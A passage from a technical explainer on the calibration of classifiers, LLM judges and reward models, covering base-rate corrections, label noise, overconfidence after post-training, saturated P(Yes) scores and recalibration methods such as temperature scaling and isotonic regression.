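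On the log-odds scale, the correction adds the same amount, here −2.20, to every score. It therefore preserves the order and the AUC, so a system that picks the best answer to one question doesn't need it. Comparing answers to different questions does require it, because a score of 0.9 would correspond to a probability of 0.5 on a hard question where 10% of the answers are correct, and 0.99 on an easy one where 90% are.

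Many different corrections make the average score match the new base rate, but they can still give the wrong probability for an individual case. In the example above, the raw scores average 0.244 at the new base rate. Multiplying them all by 0.41 brings the average to 0.10, but turns 0.9 into 0.37, when the correct value is 0.5. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) studies this problem in credit risk, where a bank may know roughly what share of borrowers will default but not which ones.

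The odds correction assumes that only the base rate has changed, and that correct and wrong candidates each look the same as before. Statisticians call this label shift. A new language model could violate the assumption by making mistakes that are more plausible than its predecessor's. Tasche notes that label shift leaves the AUC unchanged, so a change in AUC larger than chance would explain rules out label shift. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) covers how to estimate an unknown new base rate, which also requires the assumption to hold.

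Correcting a score for a new base rate does not remove errors that were already in the score. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that these errors stay the same size in log-odds, although they may grow or shrink as probabilities. Suppose a score of 0.99 should have been 0.90 at the old base rate of 50%. If the base rate falls to 10%, the correction changes the score to 0.92, but the true probability is 0.50, so the error grows from 9 percentage points to 42.

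Developers often change the base rate themselves by balancing a training set in which one class is rare. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested this on ten medical prediction tasks with data from more than 600,000 patients. They balanced the classes by discarding common cases, duplicating rare ones or creating synthetic ones. The AUC changed by no more than 0.01 on average, but the Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080. Researchers in this field seldom measure calibration. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the best-known way of creating synthetic cases, found no calibration measure in the 71 empirical studies it examined.

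In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) discarded negatives to balance a dataset that had 70 negative cases for each positive one, and the ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training set that remained, about 50 examples, because another sample of that size gave an ECE of 0.397. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having few examples from that of the changed base rate. Liu also found that the odds correction does not repair models trained on synthetic cases, because creating them changes what positive cases look like as well as how common they are.

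### Inputs unlike the training data

Training constrains a classifier's scores only for inputs similar to the training examples. Suppose a discriminator was trained on solutions of two to six steps, and each extra step raised the log-odds of correctness by 0.5. If a six-step solution has even odds, extending the trend to 20 steps adds 7 to the log-odds and gives a score of 0.999, which no training example supports. This is common for discriminators because the candidates change whenever a new language model generates them.

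A correction fitted on familiar inputs may not help with unfamiliar ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested classifiers of satellite images. Under heavy cloud, models pretrained on satellite images had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.400 before correction and 0.403 after a correction fitted on clear images.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested image classifiers on photographs with added noise, blur and other distortions. Distortion generally raised the networks' confidence relative to their accuracy. Older networks that were already overconfident became more so. Some newer networks had been underconfident on clean photographs, and their ECE fell even as they made more mistakes, because the rise in relative confidence partly offset their underconfidence. A low ECE on unfamiliar inputs may therefore be a coincidence. Recalibrating one of these newer networks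 on clean photographs raised its ECE on the most distorted ones by 0.034.

Unfamiliar inputs can also make the ranking wrong. In the example of the 20-step solution, every long answer, correct or not, would rank above every short answer with moderate odds. The base-rate correction wouldn't fix this, because adding the same constant to every answer's log-odds doesn't change their order.

### Labels that measure something other than correctness

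A classifier trained with log loss estimates the probability of its training label. If the label stands in for correctness imperfectly, a score can be perfectly calibrated for the label and still be wrong about correctness. Let c be the probability that a candidate is correct, a the chance that a correct candidate gets a positive label, and b the chance that a wrong one does. Then

P(positive label) = a · c + b · (1 − c).

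A training set might label a program positive if it passes a short set of tests. If every correct program passes (a = 1) and 30% of wrong programs also pass (b = 0.3), a program with an even chance of being correct has a 65% chance of passing. The ideal score for predicting the label is then 0.65, which overstates the chance that the program is correct by 15 percentage points. Checking calibration against the same tests would not reveal the error. That requires a sample with better labels, such as labels from a more thorough set of tests.

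If raters approve correct answers at one rate and wrong answers at a lower rate, and both rates are the same for all candidates, a discriminator that predicts approval still ranks candidates by their chance of being correct. If the rates vary between candidates, it may not. Suppose raters approve every correct answer, 60% of fluent wrong answers, and 10% of clumsy wrong answers. A fluent answer with a 40% chance of being correct then has a 76% chance of approval, while a clumsy answer with a 60% chance of being correct has a 64% chance. A discriminator that predicts approval perfectly will rank the fluent answer first, although it is less likely to be correct.

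There is little direct evidence on how much label noise affects calibration. Minderer and colleagues found that networks pretrained on social media hashtags, which are noisy labels for images, were less well calibrated than similar networks of the same accuracy pretrained on conventional labels. But networks pretrained without any labels were also less well calibrated, so label noise may not be the reason.

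### What selection does to the winning score

A best-of-N system uses only the highest score on each list, so calibration matters more for the winners than for candidates overall. Errors are often largest at the top of the scale. In the previous section's worked example, 40% of candidates scored 0.95, which was 0.25 too high. If a system draws eight candidates independently from that population, at least one scores 0.95 in 98% of cases, so the winner's score is nearly always 0.25 too high.

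Recalibrating on all candidates fixes that example, but it can fail when queries differ in difficulty. Suppose easy and hard queries are equally common and each has ten candidates. On an easy query, nine candidates score 0.8, and 85% of such candidates are correct. On a hard query, only one candidate scores 0.8, and it is correct 35% of the time. All the remaining candidates have lower scores. Over the whole population, the score is calibrated at 0.8:

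(9 · 0.85 + 1 · 0.35) / 10 = 0.80.

The system picks one winner per query, and every winner scores 0.8. Half of the winners come from hard queries, although only a tenth of the candidates with that score did. The share of correct winners is (0.85 + 0.35)/2, or 60%.

A stronger form of calibration prevents this. Let q be the query and s₁ to s_N the scores of its candidates. The requirement is that, for every candidate i,

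P(candidate i is correct | q, s₁, …, s_N) = sᵢ.

The scores determine which candidate wins, except in ties, which the system breaks at random. So once we know the query and all the scores, learning that a candidate won gives us no more information about whether it is correct. If a score is the probability of correctness given the query and all the scores, it is therefore still accurate for the winner. In the example, the rival scores carry extra information, because nine high scores indicate an easy query and a single high score indicates a hard one. A score computed without this information can be calibrated on average and still misstate the probability that the winner is correct.

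If the system uses the winning score to decide whether to accept an answer, the reliability diagram should include only winning answers, chosen from lists of the same length as those the system ranks in practice.

### Are modern classifiers still overconfident?

In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that modern networks were much less well calibrated than those of a decade earlier, which made overconfidence a prominent topic. They tested networks on both images and text.

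| Data | Network | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Small images, 100 classes | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% |
| Small images, 100 classes | DenseNet, 40 layers | 10.37% |
| Small images, 100 classes | Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 15.0% |
| Small images, 100 classes | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% |
| ImageNet photographs, 1,000 classes | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% |
| ImageNet photographs, 1,000 classes | DenseNet, 161 layers | 6.28% |
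| News articles, 20 topics | Averaging network, 3 layers | 8.02% |
| Reuters articles, 8 topics | Averaging network, 3 layers | 0.85% |

Calibration depends on the data as well as the architecture. The same kind of text network had an ECE of 8.02% on one dataset and 0.85% on another. It made few mistakes on the second, so its average confidence could not exceed its accuracy by much.

Guo and colleagues also varied one design choice at a time. Adding layers or widening them could reduce the number of mistakes but raised the ECE. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values during training, had the same effect. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration, and kept improving it well beyond the strength that gave the best accuracy. These results fit the account of growing logits, since larger networks fit their training labels more easily and weight decay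 restrains the weights. Dividing all the logits of the 110-layer ResNet by a single constant also reduced its ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%, so most of its calibration error came from the scale of the logits. However, Guo and colleagues did not claim to have established the causes of miscalibration.

One network can be both more accurate and better calibrated than another. In *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) measured four networks on the same 100-class task. The most accurate had an error rate of 22.5% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 5.3%, while another had an error rate of 26.4% and an ECE of 19.9%.

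Minderer and colleagues challenged the trend more broadly in 2021 with 180 image models from 16 families. Several of the newer families, including Vision Transformers, whose architecture was adapted from language models, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the older networks. Within most families, larger models still had a slightly higher ECE after rescaling removed any general over- or underconfidence. But neither model size nor the amount of pretraining data could explain the differences between families. One model had the same ECE, 0.0185, whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture was the main reason, but did not isolate its effect.

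In 2025, by contrast, Hekler and colleagues found that a recent network, ConvNeXt, was underconfident. It was also less well calibrated than an older Vision Transformer, as Guo and colleagues might have expected. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly and had an ECE of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 0.038. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, image augmentation and regularisation as possible reasons, but leave the question open. Rescaling the logits reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016, so here too most of the error was in the scale of the logits.

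Scale is just as important in vision-language models, which classify an image by computing its similarity, between −1 and 1, to a written description of each class. Suppose there are 100 descriptions, and the correct one has a similarity of 0.3 while the others have 0.2. Applying a softmax directly gives the correct class a probability of 1.1%. Multiplying the similarities by 100 first raises this to 99.6% without changing the ranking. The difference in scale explains how two recent findings can both be true. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports that raw similarities from the models CLIP and SigLIP give nearly uniform, underconfident probabilities. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average ECE of only 4.43% on ten image tasks for a model without task-specific training, ranging from 1.60% on everyday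 objects to 9.12% on satellite images.

Calibration results on one kind of data may not carry over to another. Hekler and colleagues found that among recent networks on ImageNet, the less accurate ones were better calibrated, but when they adapted four of their architectures to medical images, the less accurate ones were worse calibrated. ConvNeXt and the older ResNet, which both process images through small local filters, had lower calibration errors than the transformers on all four medical datasets.

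## Why language-model judges and reward models are overconfident

A language model is also a classifier. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Pretraining tends to calibrate these probabilities, at least for short answers. Post-training, which turns the model into an assistant, usually makes them too extreme. Reward models have the further problem that their training data does not determine what a single score means.

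### Reading a probability from a judge

As the first section explained, a judge's score can be the probability that it gives to the token "Yes" after reading a question and a candidate answer. Some probability goes to irrelevant tokens, so Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, normalise over the two verdicts:

P(Yes) = q(Yes) / [q(Yes) + q(No)],

where q(Yes) is the total probability of all tokens that count as "Yes", and q(No) is the same for "No". If "Yes" gets 0.60, "No" gets 0.20 and everything else gets 0.20, the score is 0.75. With one token for each verdict, P(Yes) is the sigmoid of the difference between their logits.

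A loose rule for matching "no" picks up 765 tokens in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3, including unintended ones such as "not" and "November". But in Gulati and Wunder's tests, counting only exact matches changed the AUC by at most 0.0011. Using only the 20 most probable tokens, which is all that commercial interfaces often return, changed it by less than 0.0001.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar score called P(True). The model answers a question, the answer goes into a new prompt, and the score is the probability the model then assigns to the answer being true. A judge can also write its confidence as a percentage or a phrase such as "somewhat high". This works even when an interface hides the token probabilities, but the stated confidence is generated text and need not match them.

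### Why pretraining can calibrate a judge

Pretraining minimises log loss on the next token. When a multiple-choice question labels its options A to D, predicting the correct letter is an ordinary classification problem.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why this should produce calibrated probabilities. Suppose that on some group of questions a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 70%, but the answer is correct only 60% of the time. If we treat all the other answers as one alternative, the average log loss is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. That assumption can fail,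 as it did for the overfitted classifiers in the previous section.

Confidence is harder to measure for longer answers because the same answer can be worded in many ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues sample many responses to a question, group them by meaning, and use the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. To correct that share, a model has to adjust the probabilities of its first few tokens, so it must be able to predict its answer before it starts writing. This is plausible for a one-word answer but less so when the answer depends on reasoning the model has not yet written.

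Their experiments fit this account. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Pretrained models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated in any of these three answer styles.

Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration in pretrained models in 2022. They tested Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The largest models were well calibrated if the prompt listed the options with letters. Without a visible list, a model would split the probability of one answer between phrasings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples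 in the prompt.

P(True) was also well calibrated when the prompt contained examples, and less so without them. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and had less effect on the AUC, so a developer who adds them to a judge's prompt may see a much better reliability diagram but nearly the same ranking.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 measured the model's calibration on part of MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The ECE was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it.

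### What post-training rewards

Suppose a model can tell that option A has a 70% chance of being correct and option B a 30% chance. Let q be the probability with which it answers A. Log loss is lowest at q = 0.7. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is highest at q = 1. The model earns most by always answering A, so training pushes the probability towards 1 although the evidence for A has not changed. Human preferences have the same effect. If 70% of raters prefer one response, a model that maximises their approval should always give that response.

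Many training methods include a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. If the original model answered A with probability 0.7, the best odds for A become

(0.7/0.3) · exp(0.4/β).

With β = 0.1, this gives a probability of 0.992. A stronger penalty would preserve more of the original calibration, but some developers now leave the penalty out.

Common scoring rules also favour guessing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, compared with 0 for abstaining.

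*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the effect of post-training on six open models, using the probabilities of the answer letters on MMLU. It tested each post-trained model with a plain prompt and in the chat format, which marks the user's and assistant's turns.

| Model | ECE, pretrained | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat format | Accuracy, pretrained to chat |
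|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 63% to 69% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74% to 79% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 68% to 73% |
| Qwen3, 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81% to 83% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49% to 58% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73% to 74% |

Post-training raised the ECE by 13 percentage points on average, and the chat format added nearly 3 more. Every model also became more accurate. The increase in ECE ranged from 5 points for the larger Llama to 36 for the smaller Gemma. Because post-training combines several stages, the comparison can't show which of them caused the increase.

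### Asking for a percentage, and whose answer it is

In a second experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models about each of the four options in turn, much as a judge has to assess several candidates for one query. They compared P(True), a stated percentage, and a phrase chosen from a seven-point scale.

For the post-trained models in the chat format, the average ECE was 0.29 for P(True), 0.61 for percentages and 0.50 for phrases. Only a quarter of the options were correct, so a model that gave every option 100% would have an ECE of 0.75. The smaller Gemma came close, with 0.71 for its stated percentages. The Brier scores were just as poor. With P(True), only the larger Llama did better than 0.1875, the Brier score from giving every option 0.25.

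Stated percentages were worse calibrated than P(True) in all six post-trained models. This conflicts with a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, which found that the stated confidence of post-trained models was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Which method is better calibrated probably depends on the model and the prompt. The pretrained models also had an average ECE of 0.39 with stated percentages, against 0.10 with P(True), so post-training only partly explains why stated percentages are unreliable.

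In the same experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed identical answers either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written them, or in the user's turn. The models assigned higher confidence to answers in the assistant's turn.

| Way of asking | Extra confidence in "own" answer | Extra ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 9.8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 17.9 points |
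| Phrase | 26.8 points | 26.1 points |

These are averages over six models. For stated percentages, the extra confidence ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama to 35 for the larger Qwen. The researchers supplied the same answers in both conditions, so the effect comes from the answer's position. Sycophancy, the tendency of post-trained models to agree with their users, would have the opposite effect, making answers in the user's turn look better.

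Moving the answers to the user's turn improves calibration without retraining. It might not change a ranking if being in the assistant's turn had raised every candidate's score equally. Position matters more when a system has a model compare its own earlier answer, still in the assistant's turn, with answers pasted in from other models, because the model's own answer then gets a higher score for a reason unrelated to its quality.

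### When the verdict follows written reasoning

Many judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. This can improve accuracy, but it changes the meaning of the verdict's probability. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues studied this in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026). They tested three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on answering commonsense multiple-choice questions and judging whether prompts were safe. They measured a model's confidence as the probability of the token that gave its final decision.

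The models generated 64 responses to each question. In 94.6% to 99.9% of these responses, depending on the model and the task, the decision token had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was correct.

To find out why, they took a question that the model had answered with near certainty and replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that had led to the opposite decision on a different question. The model switched its decision in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The final token seems to copy the conclusion of whatever reasoning comes before it. If its probability reflected how well the decision suited the question, the mismatched reasoning should have lowered that probability.

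The model's overall probability for an answer averages over all the reasoning it might have written:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) · P(answer | question, reasoning).

Suppose seven out of ten pieces of reasoning lead to "Yes" and three lead to "No", and the final token always has a probability near 1. The overall probability of "Yes" is about 0.7, but each response shows a probability near 1 for its own verdict. Sampling several responses and counting the verdicts gives an estimate of the 0.7, but takes several times as much compute. That estimate may still be poorly calibrated, since Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by sampling and found that step-by-step reasoning could harm calibration.

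Yaldiz and colleagues also compared two ways of training the models on 500 examples per task. Supervised fine-tuning minimised log loss on the correct decision, with no written reasoning. Reinforcement learning sampled a group of responses with reasoning, gave each a reward of 1 or 0 for its decision, and made the responses that scored above the group's average more likely.

| Task and model | Starting accuracy and ECE | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
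|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense, 1.7B | 67.5%, 0.299 | 68.6%, 0.074 | 73.7%, 0.244 |
| Common sense, 8B | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 |
| Safety, 1.7B | 82.2%, 0.162 | 83.7%, 0.035 | 87.8%, 0.122 |
| Safety, 8B | 81.8%, 0.173 | 88.1%, 0.039 | 88.8%, 0.107 |

The models were already overconfident before reinforcement learning, which failed to remove the problem. A correct response earns the same reward whether its decision token has a probability of 0.6 or 0.999, and almost no responses had moderate probabilities that training could have favoured. The ECE still fell, mainly because the models made fewer mistakes. For the smallest model on common-sense questions, accuracy rose by 6.2 points and the ECE fell by 5.5.

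Supervised fine-tuning did much better on calibration, as we would expect from log loss on the correct label. The comparison has a weakness, though, because the fine-tuned models also stopped writing out their reasoning. The improvement could come from the loss function, from the missing reasoning, or from both. (Adding a log-loss term for the decision token to reinforcement learning lowered the ECE by up to 9 points.)

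### How often P(Yes) saturates

A score is saturated when it lies very close to 0 or 1. Gulati and Wunder measured how often scores were saturated when three open models judged their own solutions to mathematics problems. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school problems, and MATH, a set of harder, competition-style problems. The judge saw a complete solution and gave its verdict immediately. The last column of the table replaces P(Yes) with a yes or no.

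| Judge and problems | Wrong solutions | P(Yes) within 0.02 of 0 or 1 | AUC of P(Yes) | AUC of bare verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, school | 6% | 96% | 0.848 | 0.703 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, school | 8% | 96% | 0.873 | 0.582 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school | 18% | 75% | 0.697 | 0.545 |
| Gemma 3 12B, competition | 18% | 95% | 0.822 | 0.602 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, competition | 27% | 89% | 0.848 | 0.614 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, competition | 49% | 68% | 0.696 | 0.522 |

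Saturated scores still contained much of the ranking information. Qwen2.5's scores on school problems were nearly all close to 0 or 1, yet their AUC was 0.873, compared with 0.582 for the verdict alone. Scores of 0.9991 and 0.99999 have log-odds of 7.0 and 11.5, but both round to 1.00 at two decimal places. A system that ranks with P(Yes) should therefore store the log-probabilities or logits at full precision.

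Exact ties were much rarer than saturated scores. Gemma's 1,319 scores on school problems took only 144 distinct values. Of those scores, 1,270 were close to 0 or 1, but the largest group of identical scores had 64 members.

Saturation does not prove overconfidence, because Gemma solved 94% of the school problems and a score near 1 was therefore usually justified. Gulati and Wunder chose not to report calibration error because their study concerns only the order of the scores. Their AUC figures come from one solution per problem, so they measure how well the scores separate correct from incorrect solutions across different problems, not among solutions to the same problem.

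Some commercial models often produce exact ties. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini gave its answer a probability of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. If a judge gave exactly 1.0 to 45.7% of candidates, independently of one another, two or more candidates in a list of eight would tie for first place 94% of the time.

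### Reward models have no fixed zero

As the first section explained, reward models learn from pairs of responses, and adding any amount C(x) to every reward for a prompt x leaves the differences between rewards unchanged. For a preferred response y and a rejected response y′, the usual training loss is

−ln σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where σ is the sigmoid and r is the reward. The loss depends only on a difference, so no number of such comparisons can determine C(x).

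Suppose a reward model gives two responses to one prompt rewards of 3 and 1, and two responses to another prompt rewards of −1 and −3. Both differences are 2, so for each prompt the model predicts an 88% chance that raters prefer the first response. A system that accepts responses with rewards above zero would accept both responses to the first prompt and neither response to the second. If we add 4 to both rewards for the second prompt, the model fits its training data just as well, but the system now accepts all four responses.

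Applying a sigmoid to a single reward doesn't produce a calibrated probability. The result lies between 0 and 1, and a cut-off at 0.5 is the same as a cut-off at zero on the original scale. σ(r) is the chance of beating a response whose reward is zero, but training doesn't determine how good such a response would be. The comparisons used in training also don't show whether the preferred response was correct, since raters may have chosen the better of two wrong answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore advises adding a calibration step before using rewards as confidence, for example in safety checks.

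The scale of the rewards, unlike C(x), affects the loss. Doubling the rewards in the example would change the predicted preference from 88% to 98%, and the training data can show which is closer to the truth. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, so two causes of overconfidence from the previous section, growing logits and too few examples, can apply here too.

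### Measured calibration of reward models

Because single rewards have no fixed meaning, researchers usually test whether the predicted preferences are calibrated. *RewardUQ* (2026) counts every pair in both orders, with opposite labels. If the preferred response always came first, a model that gave every first response a probability of 1 would appear perfectly calibrated.

*WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE of 2.76% for a reward model trained on ordinary conversations between people and chatbots, and 8.81% for an older model, ArmoRM. Both figures are for recalibrated scores. The researchers fitted a correction, σ(a · difference + b), on half of the test pairs and measured the ECE on the other half. ArmoRM's remaining error suggests that the two-parameter correction was not flexible enough for it. The raw scores of either model could be much more poorly calibrated.

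*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tested reward models that predict a probability for each quality rating. It grouped the ratings into bad, normal and good, then compared them with labels that GPT-4o and human raters had checked. An ordinary Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters had an ECE of 26.7%, while two reward models of the same size had 10.6% and 5.2%. The reward models were also more accurate, at 81% and 91% against 70%, so part of the improvement may reflect fewer mistakes. These figures are not comparable with WildReward's, which concern preferences between two responses rather than the quality of a single response.

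Thies and colleagues tested many existing Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones. They converted the four rewards into each response's probability of being the best. Models with a lower ECE tended to be more accurate, though not always. The link was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic responses, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. They suggest that a reward model's confidence is less informative in mathematics because a small slip can ruin an answer.

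### Where confidence is still useful

Miscalibration caused by post-training can sometimes be corrected. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated at first, but became fairly well calibrated on several tests after a temperature adjustment, which divides all the logits by one constant. This suggests that post-training had mostly scaled up the logits. The adjustment can't help when a model writes out its reasoning and the final token only copies the conclusion, because correct and wrong decisions then have almost the same probability.

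More capable models may be better calibrated. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were correct 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 answers with a similar probability were correct only 55% of the time. Among the six open models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested on MMLU, the larger model in each family was also better calibrated after post-training. But the larger Gemma was worse calibrated than the smaller Llama, so size does not reliably predict calibration across families.

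The gap between the log-probabilities of a judge's two possible verdicts can show which comparisons are doubtful. *CAMEL* (2026) describes a judge that chooses between responses A and B, and measures its confidence as |ln P(A) − ln P(B)|. Most correct choices had large gaps, while errors were concentrated among small ones. The system uses the gap to decide when the judge should reconsider. This evidence comes from training examples, so the gap may be less informative on new ones.

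The judge's internal activations may also contain information that its verdict does not reflect. Gulati and Wunder trained a small classifier on these activations, recorded as the judge gave its verdict. The classifier had a higher AUC than P(Yes) in five of the six cases in the table above. For Llama on competition problems, its AUC was 0.865, compared with 0.696 for P(Yes). But training it required thousands of labelled solutions, and when they trained it on one set of problems and applied it to the other, it did worse than P(Yes) in five of six tests.

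GPT-4o can be well calibrated on average after recalibration, even though many of its scores are exactly 1.0. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, its recalibrated ECE was at most 4.8% on every benchmark. But recalibration gives the same new value to every answer that scored 1.0, so it can't separate the correct ones from the wrong.

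## Correcting or compressing scores without cutting them in two

Recalibration fits a map from raw scores to probabilities, using labelled examples held out from training. Four maps are common. In the table, σ is the sigmoid and z is the discriminator's logit. If only a probability s is available, z = ln(s/(1 − s)).

| Method | New score | Labels needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(z/T) | A few hundred | Leaves 0.5 at 0.5, so it can't correct for a changed base rate |
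| Platt scaling | σ(a·z + b) | A few hundred | The true curve has another shape |
| Histogram binning | Share correct among labelled examples in the same bin | About 100 per bin | Noisy shares, and ties within each bin |
| Isotonic regression | Best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises | About as many as binning | Ties, and values of exactly 0 or 1 at the ends |

These label counts are rough. A share estimated from 100 examples has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so ten bins need about 1,000 labels. Platt scaling fits only two numbers, so it needs fewer. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) found that their discriminator's probabilities reached their best quality with about 100 labels, although they used 1,024 in their main experiments.

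Temperature and Platt scaling fit their parameters by minimising log loss on the labelled examples. Platt scaling can correct two of the distortions described earlier. Its parameter a shrinks logits that have grown too large, and b adds a constant to the log-odds, as the base-rate correction does.

Kweon, Kang and Yu (2022), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities with Personalized Ranking Models*, show when Platt scaling has exactly the right shape. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong candidates follow normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same variance v. With base rate π, the log-odds that a candidate with score s is correct are

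(μ₁ − μ₀)·s/v + (μ₀² − μ₁²)/(2v) + ln(π/(1 − π)),

which is a straight line in s. If the means are 2 and 0, the variance is 1 and half the candidates are correct, the log-odds are 2s − 2. But if the wrong candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 2, the log-odds become −0.375s² + 2s − 1.31. This curve peaks at s = 2.67 and then falls, because the widely spread wrong candidates dominate the highest scores. Kweon and colleagues add a squared term to Platt scaling to capture unequal variances, and constrain the curve to keep rising so that the ranking survives. If the highest scores really do belong mostly to wrong candidates, the constraint preserves a bad ranking.

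A more flexible map is not necessarily better. Guo and colleagues compared the methods on the classifiers described earlier. The figures are ECEs in per cent.

| Network and data | Before | Temperature | Isotonic | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 110 layers, images in 100 classes | 16.53 | 1.26 | 4.99 | 2.66 |
| LeNet, 5 layers, images in 100 classes | 4.85 | 2.02 | 2.35 | 6.48 |
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 6.63 | 1.84 | 1.65 | 1.93 |
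| Reuters articles, 8 topics | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.15 | 1.75 |

The three methods did about equally well on the film reviews, which have two classes and are the closest to a discriminator's task. On the Reuters articles, where the network's calibration error was already small, all three made the ECE slightly worse. Guo and colleagues also tried a version of Platt scaling that mixes the logits of all the classes. This version raised the ResNet's ECE to 25.49% on a task with 100 classes, where it has 10,100 parameters and they had only 5,000 images to fit them on.

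### What each map does to an order

Temperature scaling of a single yes-or-no score never changes a ranking, because the map is strictly increasing. The same is true of Platt scaling when a is positive. A negative a means that higher scores went with wrong candidates in the labelled sample.

Isotonic regression can create ties. It sorts the n labelled examples by raw score and finds new values m₁ ≤ m₂ ≤ … ≤ mₙ that minimise Σ(yᵢ − mᵢ)², where yᵢ is 1 for a correct example and 0 for a wrong one. The usual algorithm, pool adjacent violators, starts with each example's label as its value. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it pools the examples with those two values and gives them all the average of their labels, so they tie. It repeats this until no value is higher than the next.

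| Raw score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the first pooling | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Final value | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

Three different scores now share the value 1/3. The top two share 1, as would any new candidate scoring above 0.9. Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss*, warn that a value of 1 is too optimistic here, since it may rest on a single labelled example. They use the original scores to break ties among the labelled examples, and draw straight lines between the fitted values to score new ones. If those lines join every labelled score, new candidates scoring between 0.4 and 0.7 still tie, so it is safer to break their ties by raw score too.

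Menon and colleagues also prove that, given enough data, isotonic regression recovers the true probabilities if the original scores rank candidates as well as possible. Such scores are a strictly increasing function of the true probability, so candidates with the same score have the same true probability, and a calibrated map must return it. A developer can therefore train a discriminator to rank well and recalibrate it afterwards.

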